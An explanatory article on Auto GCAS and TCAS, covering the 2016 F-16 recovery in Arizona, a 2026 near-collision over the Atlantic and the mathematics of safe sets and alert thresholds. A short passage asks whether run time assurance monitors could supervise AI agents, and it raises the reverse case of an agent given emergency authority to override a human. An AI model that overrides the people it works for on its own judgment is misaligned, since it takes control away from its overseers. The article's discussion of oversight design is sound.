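# Last-moment automatic intervention in aircraft collision avoidance, and whether it carries over to AI agents

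## Two ways to intervene at the last moment

An aircraft collision avoidance system is on-board equipment that predicts a collision with the ground or another aircraft and intervenes shortly before it would happen. Airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which detects other aircraft through their transponders, radios that reply to a signal with the aircraft's identity and altitude. When two aircraft come too close, TCAS instructs the pilots to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed. Some American fighters carry the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If it predicts an impact, it takes the controls and flies the aircraft away from the ground.

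Both systems leave the pilot alone until a collision is near. Autonomous vehicle engineers have adopted the same idea to supervise control software that nobody can fully check in advance. Two events, ten years apart, show what each system does.

### Arizona, May 2016

In May 2016 a student pilot was flying an F-16 over the Arizona desert while his instructor watched from another aircraft. The student lost consciousness in a hard turn at more than 400 knots because the acceleration drained the blood from his brain. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) puts the turn at nearly 9 g, or nearly nine times the force of gravity, while *Point of Recovery*, the US Air Force's account by Shapiro, puts it at "more than 8-G". The turn became a dive, and the aircraft fell from above 17,000 ft to below 8,000 ft in less than ten seconds.

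The instructor radioed the student "two recover" as the aircraft passed 12,500 ft, again at 11,000 ft, and a third time, shouting, at 9,000 ft. A recorded voice in the cockpit called "altitude, altitude" just above 11,000 ft and "pull up" at around 8,000 ft. All of these warnings required a conscious pilot to respond. At about the time of the third radio call, Auto GCAS took over, rolled the wings level and pulled the nose up. Hobbs and colleagues report that the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 ft above the ground. Shapiro reports that it descended to under 4,400 ft, which is compatible if that figure is a height above sea level, but the article does not specify.

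According to Shapiro, less than four seconds remained before impact. The instructor, Major Luke O'Sullivan, could not tell from outside whether the software or the student had saved the aircraft, and found out only from the cockpit recording after the flight.

### The Atlantic, July 2026

At 01:23 UTC on 10 July 2026, an Iberia Airbus A321XLR flying from Recife to Madrid and an Air Europa Boeing 787-9 flying from Madrid to São Paulo were approaching each other head-on at 36,000 ft, on the same airway south-west of the Canary Islands. *Aviões quase colidiram nas Canárias. Um alarme evitou tragédia* (Expresso das Ilhas, 2026), which summarises the preliminary account of the Spanish accident investigators, CIAIAC, gives a total of 472 people aboard the two aircraft. The Iberia crew received a traffic alert and then an order to descend, while the Air Europa crew received an order to climb. The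 Airbus descended 500 ft, the Boeing climbed 400 ft, and both continued to their destinations without injury or damage.

Nobody has yet explained how the two aircraft came to be at the same altitude. The Dutch aviation site Up in the Sky reports that both crews had permission to fly at 36,000 ft, but FlyMag's *Opposite-Direction Conflict at FL360 Triggers Dual TCAS Advisories Over Atlantic* (2026) lists whether the clearances were valid among the questions CIAIAC had yet to settle. The controllers' union SPICA made the event public on 17 July. La Voz de Lanzarote's *An anti-collision system avoided an incident between two planes* (2026) gives the investigation's file number as IN-017/2026. As of early October 2026, CIAIAC appears to have published no further report.

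How close the aircraft came is also unknown. Cristina Valido, a member of the Spanish parliament, wrote in a question to the government that the crews reacted when they were less than two nautical miles apart. That figure comes from her party, not the investigators, and it may be wrong. Two airliners flying head-on, each at a typical cruising speed of 480 knots, close two nautical miles in about seven and a half seconds, and TCAS normally gives its orders much earlier than that. The 500 ft and the 400 ft also can't be added together to get a measured separation of 900 ft. As FlyMag points out, the two crews may not have started their manoeuvres at the same instant, and CIAIAC has published neither the vertical nor the horizontal distance at which they passed.

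### Acting and commanding

Auto GCAS moves the controls itself, as it did in Arizona. TCAS issues spoken orders that pilots must carry out, as two crews did over the Atlantic. An order to pull up would not have helped the F-16 student in Arizona, who had already failed to hear two automatic warnings and three calls from his instructor. An order was enough for the airline crews, who were awake and trained, though pilots do not always obey one.

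Hobbs and colleagues supply a general description that makes the difference precise. They call the arrangement run time assurance. A primary controller, which may be a human pilot or a piece of software, does the ordinary work and proposes a control input. A monitor lets this input through unchanged as long as it is safe. When it is not, a backup controller replaces or modifies it, changing as little as possible. On their definition the critical feature is the power to alter an unsafe input. Auto GCAS has that power. TCAS in its usual form does not: it has the monitor, but the backup controller is the same pilot who was flying the aircraft into trouble. (The line has blurred a little, since Airbus offers an option in which the autopilot flies the TCAS order.)

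The same paper explains why there is a last moment at all. It distinguishes two sets of states that a vehicle can be in. The constraint set, written C_A, contains every state in which the vehicle has not yet broken a limit; for an aircraft, every state in which it has not hit anything. The safe set, C_S, is a smaller set inside it. If the vehicle is in C_S at some time t₀, the controller can keep it there from then on:

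x(t₀) ∈ C_S ⟹ x(t) ∈ C_S for all t ≥ t₀

A car two feet from a wall and heading toward it at 100 miles per hour is still in the constraint set because it has not hit the wall, but it is outside the safe set because no brakes can stop it in time. A supervisor therefore has to intervene while the vehicle is still in the safe set, rather than wait for it to break a limit. The last safe moment is the last instant at which the vehicle is in the safe set.

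Hobbs and colleagues stress that the size and shape of the safe set depend on the controller. A computer that flies the recovery itself can begin it within a fraction of a second. A pilot must hear an order, understand it and move the controls, while the aircraft keeps closing with the other one. A system that commands the pilot therefore has a smaller safe set and must give its order sooner, which means it also gives orders in more situations that the pilot would have resolved alone.

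The drawback of a system that acts directly is that the pilot can't review its decision first. An airline pilot who receives a TCAS order must follow it at once unless doing so would endanger the flight, and that exception lets the pilot catch a bad order. Auto GCAS starts to roll a fighter aircraft without that check, so the software has to be right about the ground, the aircraft's position and the manoeuvre.

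### What comes before

The two systems address different accidents. Controlled flight into terrain (CFIT) is a crash in which a working aircraft is flown into the ground. The pilot may be disoriented, busy with a target, or unconscious, as in Arizona. In *Symposium presents case study in saving lives*, an Air Force report from before Auto GCAS entered service, Mayer counts 87 F-16s and 69 lives lost this way since 1979. The other accident is a mid-air collision. Terrain is fixed and mapped, but another aircraft moves, has its own crew, and is invisible to TCAS if its transponder is off.

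For airliners, several other protections come first, beginning with the design of routes and the allocation of cruising heights. Controllers issue clearances, and pilots read them back so that the controller can catch mistakes. Controllers also hand traffic over from one sector to the next. Where there is radar, they can see a conflict develop, and ground computers can alert them to it. In clear air by day, the crew may also see the other aircraft.

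Some of these layers were weak over the Atlantic. Up in the Sky describes the airspace as lacking radar coverage, so controllers kept aircraft apart by procedure, using agreed heights, routes and times. ICAO's *State Report 2025 Spain Canarias ACC* (2025), which covers the control centre responsible, listed satellite-based tracking as planned for 2026. It listed a tool that predicts conflicts some way ahead as expected by 2027, and only for sectors with surveillance and VHF radio. Valido asked the government whether any automatic alert on the ground covered the two flights. TCAS works from the aircraft's own equipment and needs none of these systems, so it could still detect a conflict that the controllers had not resolved.

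A fighter on a training flight has fewer safeguards against hitting the ground. The pilot looks out and reads the instruments, an instructor or wingman may be watching, and the cockpit gives warnings. All of these safeguards depend on the pilot's attention, which is why they failed together in Arizona.

### The vocabulary

TCAS alerts come in two stages. A traffic advisory (TA) points out nearby traffic so that the crew can look for it and get ready. Pilots must not manoeuvre in response to a TA alone. A resolution advisory (RA) is an order to climb, descend, level off or keep the present vertical speed. It takes priority over a contrary instruction from air traffic control. If both aircraft carry TCAS, the two sets coordinate over their transponder link so that one crew climbs and the other descends, as happened in July 2026. When the aircraft are moving safely apart, the crews hear "clear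 of conflict" and return to their clearance.

Auto GCAS recovers the aircraft with a fly-up. It rolls the aircraft until the wings are level and then pulls up, at 5 g in Shapiro's description. Once the path is safe, it returns control to the pilot.

A nuisance activation is an alert or intervention that comes when the pilot was in control and would have avoided the danger unaided. For an airline crew, a needless order is a disturbance, and a few every year may teach them to doubt the next one. For a fighter pilot who is flying low on purpose, a needless fly-up can spoil an attack or lift the aircraft into an enemy's view. The designers of Auto GCAS ranked their requirements with this in mind. According to Shapiro, the first is to do no harm, which rules out manoeuvres beyond the limits of the aircraft or the pilot. The second is not to interfere with low flying, weapons delivery, air combat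 or close formation. Preventing collisions comes third, although it is the system's purpose. The order makes sense because a pilot who distrusts the system may switch it off.

An inhibit is a built-in condition under which a system withholds its alerts or interventions. For example, TCAS does not order a descent when the aircraft is close to the ground, because descending to avoid another aircraft could make it hit the ground. Each inhibit prevents some bad interventions, but it also means the system sometimes withholds an alert or intervention when a collision is coming.

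### How the two systems came into service

American airlines had been looking for a collision avoidance device since 1955. The search became urgent in 1956, when two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon and all 128 people aboard died. Early designs made little progress, and researchers didn't turn to the transponders that aircraft already carried for radar until the mid-1970s. A collision over San Diego in 1978 added pressure, and in 1981 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) chose the transponder-based design that became TCAS. Prototypes flew on scheduled Piedmont Airlines flights, with displays that only trained observers could see.

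In 1986 an airliner and a light aircraft collided over Cerritos, California. In response, Congress passed a law the next year requiring TCAS on larger airliners in American airspace, and airlines had installed it by the end of 1993. In 1996 two airliners collided near Charkhi Dadri, India, killing 349 people, and international standards required TCAS on larger passenger aircraft worldwide from 2003. The requirement now covers aircraft above 5,700 kg or with more than 19 passenger seats.

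Auto GCAS took longer to enter service, and for different reasons. The Air Force Research Laboratory began work on it in 1984, according to Mayer. Shapiro writes that improvements in digital mapping had made the system fully functional by the early 1990s, but that the Air Force then halted the programme because of accident data. In 2003 Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, reviewed the case and found that the earlier study had counted accidents without relating them to hours flown. He added the flying hours and concluded that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft occurred because pilots reacted too slowly to avoid the ground or could not react at all, not because of combat or mechanical failure.

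Development resumed in 2005 with NASA and Lockheed Martin, which builds the F-16. The laboratory's flight tests ended in the autumn of 2010, and the system entered service on F-16s in the autumn of 2014, about thirty years after the research began. More than 600 F-16s had it by 2016, and the F-35 followed from 2019. At the symposium Mayer describes, General Donald Hoffman, whose command was responsible for buying the system, said the lesson was "how you get perhaps an unwilling customer to embrace technology". If the chronology is right, persuasion took at least as long as engineering.

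### Two questions

Judging how well such designs perform requires records of the collisions they failed to prevent, the interventions nobody needed, and the interventions that made matters worse. For TCAS, it also requires a record of how pilots responded to its orders. The two rescues are not enough evidence, because both are cases in which the system worked and someone told the story afterwards.

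The other question is whether the principle, to act only when humans no longer can, holds for AI. Hobbs and colleagues give a reason to hope so. A run time assurance monitor does not depend on how the primary controller works internally, so it can check a neural network as it does a pilot, and engineers need not verify the monitor again each time someone changes the network. Hobbs and colleagues caution that the method is meant to raise confidence in a system and cannot replace all confidence in the primary controller.

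Their examples are vehicles and machines, where a few measured quantities such as position and speed describe the danger. A software agent is an AI system, usually built on a language model, that carries out tasks through computer tools and may delete files, send payments or change other programs. For such an agent, it is much less clear what corresponds to the ground, how a monitor would measure the distance to it, or which fixed manoeuvre would correspond to pulling up. The arrangement can also be reversed, so that the AI agent has the emergency authority to override a human. The justification for giving Auto GCAS that authority was a single well-tested manoeuvre against a mapped and motionless hazard, and an agent would need a different justification.

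## Theory: how Auto GCAS calculates the last safe moment

Auto GCAS can wait until late in a dive to intervene because it keeps recalculating the last moment at which it can do so safely. At every step, it checks whether the aircraft is still in its safe set. For a car heading toward a wall, the boundary of that set is a one-line formula.

### The car and the wall

Hobbs and colleagues place the wall at position 0 and call the car's position x₁, which is negative until the car reaches the wall. The car approaches at speed x₂, and its hardest braking is 1, in whatever units fit. The constraint set C_A is simply x₁ ≤ 0, while the safe set depends on the speed as well. Braking at a rate of 1 from speed x₂ takes a distance of x₂²/2, and the car has a distance of −x₁ available. It can stop in time if the first is no greater than the second, which the paper writes as

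−2x₁ − x₂² ≥ 0

If the car is 8 units from the wall, x₁ = −8. At a speed of 3, the expression is 16 − 9 = 7, and the driver has room to spare. At a speed of 4, it is exactly zero, so the driver must brake fully now and will stop just at the wall. At a speed of 5, it is −9, and the car will hit the wall whatever the driver does.

The same numbers also give the last safe moment as a time. A car that starts 20 units away and holds a speed of 4 would reach the wall after 5 units of time. It passes the 8-unit mark at time 3, which is the last safe moment. If the brakes take 1 unit of time to take effect, the car covers another 4 units of distance first, so the driver has to press the pedal at time 2. At a steady speed, a delay makes the last safe moment earlier by exactly the length of the delay.

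An aircraft can roll, pitch and turn over uneven ground, and a formula for its safe set is out of reach. Hobbs and colleagues describe the way round this. The designers fix the recovery manoeuvre in advance, and the computer simulates it from the aircraft's present state. Write φ(t; x) for the state that the aircraft reaches after flying the recovery for a time t from state x. Then x is safe if

φ(t; x) ∈ C_A for all t ≥ 0

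The aircraft is safe at a given moment if a recovery started then would keep it from ever touching the ground. The computer only has to simulate the recovery until the aircraft reaches a state the designers already know is safe, such as a steady holding circle clear of terrain. The method works best for short recoveries, because prediction errors grow the further ahead the computer simulates.

Fixing the manoeuvre can make the system intervene earlier than necessary. A pilot flying toward a ridge may be too close to pull up over it but still have room to turn away. A system that can only pull up will intervene before the aircraft gets that close, even though the pilot could still escape by turning.

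### From the aircraft's state to the fly-up

Griffin, Turner and colleagues (2012), engineers at Lockheed Martin and the Air Force Research Laboratory, describe the F-16 software in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design for Pre-Block 40 F-16 Configurations*. The software begins each cycle with the aircraft's position, height, speed, attitude and rate of turn. It uses satellite and inertial navigation to locate the aircraft on a digital map of terrain heights, which the pilot loads before take-off, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The first version, in the mid-1980s, had no map and used a radar altimeter, which measured the distance to the ground directly below and could not detect a hill in front. Since engineers switched to the stored map in 1992, the software has been able to check terrain several miles away in any direction, whatever the aircraft's attitude.

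The software next predicts the path the aircraft would follow if the fly-up began at that instant. *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project* (Skoog, 2009), a set of slides from the NASA side of the programme, divides this prediction into three phases. In the delay phase, the aircraft continues as before because commands take time to take effect. In the manoeuvre phase, the modelled autopilot rolls the wings level, pulls 5 g and climbs. In the third phase, the path continues as a straight climb. The model includes the aircraft's mass, configuration and available thrust, so the system may trigger earlier for a heavily loaded F-16 than for a light one in the same dive.

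The computer then reduces the three-dimensional terrain to a two-dimensional profile that it can compare with that path. It scans a fan-shaped area of the map that starts just ahead of the aircraft. In a turn, the fan leans into the turn. In a steep dive, it becomes an octagon, because the aircraft could leave the dive in any direction. The software divides the area into strips across the flight path and builds the profile from the highest point in each. This makes the profile conservative, because a peak at the edge of a strip is treated as if it were directly in the path.

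Neither the predicted path nor the profile is exact, so the software adds a safety buffer. The clearest account of what goes into it is FAA VAIL Project's *GCAS details*, the documentation for openGCAS, an openly published ground collision design. Its buffer covers errors in the aircraft's measured position, errors in the predicted recovery, errors in the terrain map, and the height the aircraft loses while the computers work and pass on the command. Together they come to a couple of hundred feet. The trigger is then a single comparison, repeated for every point on the predicted path:

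predicted height − terrain height < buffer

If this holds at any point, a recovery begun now would pass too close to the ground, and the time to act has come.

The F-16 has one escape path, while OpenGCAS runs the comparison for three, a straight pull-up and a climbing turn to each side, because many light aircraft turn better than they climb. It triggers only when all three have failed and flies the one that failed last. More paths let a system wait longer and avoid the needless intervention at the ridge, but each needs its own model and tests.

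Before the F-16 begins an automatic fly-up, integrity monitors check that the system's parts are working. The pilot sees converging chevrons on the head-up display and hears a warning. Then the coupler, a program in the flight controls, carries out the fly-up. Because the coupler can cancel the pilot's stick inputs, engineers must test it to the standard for flight-critical equipment and run it on redundant computers. The map scan and the path prediction can run on ordinary avionics because their output must pass the monitors before it reaches the controls.

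Auto GCAS holds the fly-up until the aircraft is on a course that clears the terrain, then returns control to the pilot. Hobbs and colleagues call such a design latched. An unlatched system would release control as soon as its trigger condition cleared, and if the pilot was still pushing the nose down, it would have to take over again almost immediately. In *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions*, Altunkaya and Özkol (2025) simulated a pilot who kept pushing the nose down against a system that releases control as soon as it can. The system's pitch commands switched rapidly on and off.

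### A worked dive

A simplified case shows the size of the numbers. A fighter is diving at 250 m/s with its nose 30° below the horizon and its wings level, over flat ground. It recovers with a 5 g pull. About 1 g of that goes to holding up the aircraft's weight, and the remaining 4 g bends its path into a circle of radius

R = V² / ((n − 1)g) = 250² / (4 × 9.81) ≈ 1,590 m

where V is the speed, n the pull in g and g the acceleration of gravity. Between the start of the pull and the bottom of the curve, the aircraft loses a height of

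R(1 − cos 30°) ≈ 213 m

In the dive, the aircraft was descending at 250 × sin 30° = 125 m/s, so it would have covered those 213 m in about 1.7 seconds if it had continued straight. The pull must therefore start about 1.7 seconds before the aircraft would otherwise hit the ground. If the automatic system needs half a second from trigger to pull, it must trigger about 2.2 seconds before impact, at a height of 276 m. If a warned pilot needs 2.5 seconds to hear, understand and pull, the warning must sound about 4.2 seconds before impact, at 526 m.

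The two delays are round figures chosen for illustration. The calculation also assumes constant speed and treats gravity as fully opposing the turn throughout, but a stricter version only lowers the 213 m to about 210 m. Leaving out the time to roll upright and a safety buffer has a larger effect. An aircraft that first spends a second rolling upright loses another 125 m, so it must begin the recovery a second sooner. A buffer of 60 m (200 ft) moves the start about another half second earlier.

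For other dives, the time needed is the delay plus V tan(γ/2) / ((n − 1)g), where γ is the dive angle. At 250 m/s and 5 g, without roll or buffer, this gives:

| Dive angle | Height lost in the pull-up | Automatic trigger (0.5 s delay) | Warning (2.5 s delay) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 24 m | 1.1 s before impact, at 46 m | 3.1 s before impact, at 133 m |
| 30° | 213 m | 2.2 s before impact, at 276 m | 4.2 s before impact, at 526 m |
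| 60° | 796 m | 4.2 s before impact, at 905 m | 6.2 s before impact, at 1,338 m |

No single height would work as a trigger, because at 276 m the first aircraft is in no danger and the third can no longer avoid hitting the ground. Skoog therefore argues that time is a better measure than distance. The engineers settled on the time still available when the system activates, which means the same thing in any dive at any speed. This time is zero if the recovery would just scrape the ground, and one second if the system could have waited another second.

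### Acting later than a warning can

In the 30° dive, a warning has to come two seconds before an automatic system would trigger, and the aircraft descends 250 m in that time. A pilot who intends to pull out at 400 m will hear the warning on every pass, even though the automatic system does not activate. Adjusting the warning cannot remove the problem, because assuming a quicker pilot reduces needless warnings but leaves pilots who react slowly with too little time to pull out.

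Griffin and colleagues report that pilots learned to ignore the earlier F-16 warning systems for this reason, and that some missed the warnings altogether. The Air Force also found that neither total nor recent flying hours predicted who would crash, and that additional training did not prevent the accidents.

An unconscious pilot cannot respond to a warning, however early it comes. Altunkaya and Özkol cite research estimating that a pilot who loses consciousness from acceleration is incapacitated for a total of 28 seconds. In that time, an aircraft in the 30° dive would descend 3,500 m.

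Designers can also use the time available to work out how large the safety buffer can be. They set a limit of 1.5 seconds, based on trials in which pilots chose their own latest moment to recover. A recovery that starts with less time available than this does not count as a nuisance. In the 30° dive, the warning has to sound 4.2 seconds before impact. An automatic recovery begun then would have two seconds available, which exceeds the limit. A recovery begun at the calculated last moment has no time available, so the designers can add a safety buffer of up to 1.5 seconds. At a descent rate of 125 m/s, that is about 190 m of height, enough to cover every uncertainty on the openGCAS list.

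An aircraft in a shallow descent loses height slowly. At 5° and 250 m/s it loses only about 22 m each second, so a 60 m buffer alone makes the system trigger almost three seconds earlier. This is probably why the F-16 has two settings. Hobbs and colleagues report a "norm" mode, with buffers that suit most flying, and a "min" mode for deliberate low flying, with smaller buffers and less protection.

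### Harm, interference, collision

These calculations serve collision avoidance, which ranks last among the system's three requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering. According to Griffin and colleagues, the higher-ranked requirement takes priority when two conflict, and the system goes inactive if a fly-up might harm the aircraft or stop the pilot from carrying out the mission.

Hobbs and colleagues list specific requirements under each principle. Under "do no harm", Auto GCAS must not start a fly-up during aerial refuelling, at too low a speed, when the wing is already at too steep an angle to the airflow, or when any subsystem it relies on has failed. If the navigation system wrongly reported which way was up, for example, the aircraft could roll upside down and pull into the ground. The pilot must also be able to interrupt a fly-up. Under "do not interfere", the system must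 not activate during a landing, and the pilot must be able to choose the protection level and switch the system off.

Whitcomb, Processor and colleagues (2011) explicitly defend ranking the avoidance of nuisances above recoveries in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test*. One pilot in a study during development thought that a single false fly-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one design would prevent 96 of every 100 crashes but irritates pilots so much that they fly with it off half the time, while another would prevent only 85 but stays on. The first prevents 48 crashes and the second 85, so avoiding nuisances can save more lives than a wider margin would. Lyons, Ho and colleagues found that test pilots' trust in the system depended on freedom from nuisances and on fly-ups that resembled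 what the pilots would have done themselves.

Hobbs and colleagues contrast Auto GCAS with lift doors, which should reopen at the slightest sign of a person in the way, because a false alarm only delays the passenger by a few seconds and the passenger can take the stairs. A fighter pilot on an attack run has no such alternative, so Auto GCAS should tolerate more missed dangers to avoid false alarms.

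Because of this choice, the system will miss some rescues. A system that shuts down when a sensor fails gives no protection for the rest of that flight unless the fault clears, and a fault in the navigation system may well disorient the pilot. The ban on activation during landings leaves a gap near the runway. Griffin and colleagues claim that the tested system could have prevented every past F-16 crash of this type that happened with the landing gear up, but this claim doesn't cover crashes with the gear down. Triggering late also leaves little margin if the map is wrong or the aircraft pulls up less sharply than the model predicts.

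The order of the requirements can't be followed literally, because a system that never activated would satisfy the first two perfectly. Skoog's version avoids this by letting the system manoeuvre, but only with "reasonable certainty that it will not make the situation worse". That certainty, like the 1.5 seconds, is a threshold that somebody has to set. Better engineering can also ease the conflict between the requirements. Edwards Air Force Base reports that after the 2010 tests, changes to the predictions, recoveries and buffers both widened the protection and reduced the potential for nuisances. More accurate predictions allow a smaller buffer, which means fewer needless fly-ups at the same level of safety.

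### "Timely and aggressive"

To design against nuisances, engineers need a definition that a computer can check. Altunkaya and Özkol, of Istanbul Technical University, report a consensus that a nuisance-free recovery is "timely and aggressive", and they express it in two conditions taken from Suplisson's doctoral thesis of 2015. Let h(t) be the aircraft's height, h_T(t) the height of the terrain beneath it and h_B the buffer. The recovery lasts from t₀ to t_f, and the aircraft is closest to the ground at t_C. The recovery is timely if

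min |h(t) − h_T(t)| = h_B, over t₀ ≤ t ≤ t_f

so that the aircraft comes down exactly to the edge of the buffer and no further. It is aggressive if at least one control input stays at its maximum or minimum allowed value from t₀ until t_C.

Neither condition is enough alone. In the 30° dive, a gentle 2 g pull begun about 7.3 seconds before impact would reach the same lowest point as a 5 g pull begun 2.2 seconds before. The gentle pull would be timely by the first condition, but it would take control from the pilot five seconds earlier than necessary. A 5 g pull begun at 7.3 seconds would be aggressive, but it would level out hundreds of metres too high. For a given dive and maximum pull, only one starting time meets both conditions, and it is the last safe moment with the buffer included.

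The definition describes the shape of the manoeuvre, but whether an intervention was a nuisance depends on what the pilot intended, which may have been to pull up moments later. The software can't detect that intention, so the best it can do is wait until an alert pilot would already have acted. A recovery can satisfy both conditions and still interrupt a pilot who was in full control and had planned to pull out a little lower.

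Altunkaya and Özkol went on to build a controller around the definition, and it works without predicting a recovery path. Let b be the aircraft's height above the buffer, b′ its rate of change and b″ its acceleration. The software takes the pitch command closest to the pilot's that satisfies

b″ + k₂b′ + k₁b ≥ 0

The term k₁b is large high above the ground, so the pilot can dive freely. As b shrinks, the inequality allows less descent. A controller with fixed k₁ and k₂ could raise the nose too early in one dive and too late in another, so the designers vary both values with pitch, bank and airspeed. A separate layer keeps the commands within the aircraft's limits.

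In 850 simulated F-16 dives from random starting conditions, it avoided the ground 849 times. The average lowest height was 100 m, equal to the chosen buffer, which is good evidence that the recoveries were timely. The claim that none was a nuisance is weaker, because all 850 runs were dives toward flat ground, with no hills to fly among and no real pilot who could object. The score used to judge the shape of the pitch commands does not measure their timing or size.

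In the one failure, the aircraft started at 1,121 m, flying at 330 m/s with its nose 65° down and banked at 97°. The controller pulled 9 g for about six seconds, but the aircraft still hit the ground. By the formula for the worked dive, an aircraft pulling 9 g from that angle loses about 800 m. That left about 320 m for rolling upright, and the aircraft was losing nearly 300 m every second. A 5 g pull like the real F-16's would have needed about 1,600 m. The aircraft was probably at or beyond the edge of its safe set when the run began, in which case no trigger could have come early enough.

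## Theory: how TCAS decides when to order a manoeuvre

Auto GCAS predicts the path of one aircraft over ground that does not move. TCAS has to predict two paths, and a separate crew flies the second aircraft. It must also leave time for a pilot to carry out the escape. The FAA sets out the rules and thresholds in its booklet *Introduction to TCAS II Version 7.1*. (TCAS II is the type that gives orders. A simpler type, TCAS I, only points out traffic.)

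### From radio replies to a time

TCAS transmits a radio interrogation, normally once a second for nearby traffic, and the transponders of other aircraft reply. The delay before a reply arrives gives the distance to the other aircraft, and the reply contains its altitude. A directional antenna supplies a rough bearing. *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (Kuchar and Drumm, 2007) explains that this bearing is generally too inaccurate to show whether a left or right turn would be safer, so TCAS gives only vertical orders. If a transponder does not report altitude, TCAS can issue a traffic advisory (TA) against that aircraft but never a resolution advisory (RA).

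From successive replies, the computer estimates how fast the distance is shrinking. It divides the range r by the closing speed v to get the time to closest approach, which engineers call tau:

τ = r / v

Two jets flying head-on, each at 480 knots, have a closing speed of 960 knots. At cruising heights the RA threshold is 35 seconds, so TCAS orders a manoeuvre when they are 960 × 35 / 3,600 ≈ 9.3 nautical miles apart. The TA threshold is 48 seconds, or 12.8 nautical miles.

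The simple formula fails when aircraft close slowly. Two aircraft on nearly parallel tracks, closing at 30 knots, would be only 0.29 nautical miles apart when tau fell to 35 seconds, and a slight turn by either could then cause a collision much sooner. TCAS therefore uses a modified time:

τ_mod = (r² − D²) / (r v)

Here D, which engineers call DMOD, is a fixed distance, 1.1 nautical miles at cruising heights. TCAS treats the time as zero inside that distance. The slow pair now reaches the threshold at about 1.26 nautical miles. The correction makes little difference for the head-on jets, which get the order at about 9.5 nautical miles instead of 9.3.

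The correction allows for an intruder that accelerates toward the aircraft at a third of g, but it is a rough approximation. *Evaluation of Proposed Changes to the ACAS Modified Tau Calculation* (Kuchar, 2006) gives the example of two aircraft 1.1 nautical miles apart and closing at 500 ft per second. The formula gives a time of zero, while an exact calculation under the same assumption gives about 13 seconds. In some slow encounters, the error leads TCAS to choose the wrong direction. Kuchar simulated two more accurate formulas. They resolved many of these encounters but slightly increased the overall risk of a near collision, and he concluded that the results did not support adopting them. Other parts of the logic may have come to depend on the old approximation.

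### The altitude test

Two aircraft can be seconds from crossing on the map and still be thousands of feet apart in altitude. TCAS therefore applies a second test before issuing an RA, which requires the other aircraft to be close in altitude already or to reach the same altitude soon. TCAS calculates the time to equal altitude by dividing the vertical separation by the rate at which it is shrinking.

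The thresholds change with height:

| Own altitude | TA | RA | D for an RA | Altitude threshold for an RA | Separation sought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1,000 ft above ground | 20 s | none | none | none | none |
| 1,000–2,350 ft above ground | 25 s | 15 s | 0.20 nmi | 600 ft | 300 ft |
| 2,350–5,000 ft | 30 s | 20 s | 0.35 nmi | 600 ft | 300 ft |
| 5,000–10,000 ft | 40 s | 25 s | 0.55 nmi | 600 ft | 350 ft |
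| 10,000–20,000 ft | 45 s | 30 s | 0.80 nmi | 600 ft | 400 ft |
| 20,000–42,000 ft | 48 s | 35 s | 1.10 nmi | 700 ft | 600 ft |
| Above 42,000 ft | 48 s | 35 s | 1.10 nmi | 800 ft | 700 ft |

Longer thresholds protect more airspace but produce more needless alerts, so the designers shortened them at lower altitudes. Another filter suppresses a resolution advisory when the bearing and range show that the aircraft will pass each other with ample horizontal separation.

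These tests are fixed arithmetic, so engineers with exact data can predict their results exactly. *A TCAS-II Resolution Advisory Detection Algorithm* (Munoz, Narkawicz and Chamberlain, 2013) describes a NASA program that identifies every two-aircraft encounter that will lead to an RA within a chosen time, and proves it correct for a simple model of flight and accurate position data. ACAS X, the successor to TCAS, looks up its advice in a precomputed table instead of using hand-written rules.

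### Choosing the order

Once both tests are met, TCAS chooses between a climb and a descent. It extends the other aircraft's path in a straight line and simulates both manoeuvres for its own aircraft. In each simulation, the pilot starts to respond after 5 seconds, and the aircraft accelerates vertically at 0.25 g until it reaches 1,500 ft per minute. TCAS normally selects the direction that gives more vertical separation at closest approach. But if one direction would take the aircraft through the other aircraft's altitude, TCAS selects the opposite direction, provided it gives at least the separation in the last column of the table.

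TCAS then chooses the strength of the order, which is the smallest change in vertical speed that achieves the required separation. In an example from Kuchar and Drumm, an aircraft is descending toward another at 1,000 ft per minute, and slowing the descent to 500 ft per minute is enough. If the other aircraft were 100 ft higher, TCAS would order the descending aircraft to stop its descent, and if it were 200 ft higher, TCAS would order a climb.

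In the head-on encounter, suppose that both jets are level at the same altitude and that only one pilot responds. An acceleration of 0.25 g is about 8 ft/s², and 1,500 ft per minute is 25 ft/s, so the aircraft takes 3.1 seconds to reach its climb rate and gains 39 ft while doing so. After the 5-second delay, that leaves 26.9 seconds of steady climb:

39 + 25 × 26.9 ≈ 710 ft

This exceeds the 600 ft TCAS target at that height. Each further second of delay reduces the gain by 25 ft, so a pilot who takes 10 seconds to respond gains about 586 ft, slightly less than the target.

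If the other crew descends in the same way, each aircraft has to move only 300 ft for the two to be 600 ft apart. TCAS then weakens the order to "level off", so that the aircraft do not stray further than necessary from their assigned heights. This may be why the two aircraft over the Atlantic moved only 500 ft and 400 ft.

### Coordinating and revising the order

When both aircraft carry TCAS II, their computers must not choose the same direction. The computer that detects the threat first chooses a direction and sends a message that restricts the other aircraft to the opposite one. It repeats the message every second until the RA ends. If both computers choose the same direction at the same instant, the aircraft with the higher transponder address switches. Each computer still works out the strength of its own order.

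TCAS keeps checking the predicted separation after the first order. If the other aircraft's manoeuvre makes that order ineffective, TCAS can increase the ordered vertical rate from 1,500 to 2,500 ft per minute, in which case its calculations assume that the pilot responds within 2.5 seconds at 0.35 g. It can also reverse the order's vertical direction. A reversal is risky because only a few seconds may remain, and Kuchar and Drumm note that in many encounters it would bring the aircraft closer together.

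Version 7.0 restricted reversals too tightly. Only the aircraft with the lower transponder address could initiate one, and the two aircraft had to be at least 100 ft apart vertically. Its computer also had to predict that the present order would fail and the opposite one would succeed. It made these predictions as if its own pilot were obeying, so if the pilot descended after an order to climb, it still predicted a successful climb. Two aircraft descending together could also stay within 100 ft of each other, which blocked a reversal. Both faults mattered in the 2002 collision at Überlingen. EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, estimated that pilots in Europe met this kind of situation more than fifty times a year and that it might cause a collision every four years.

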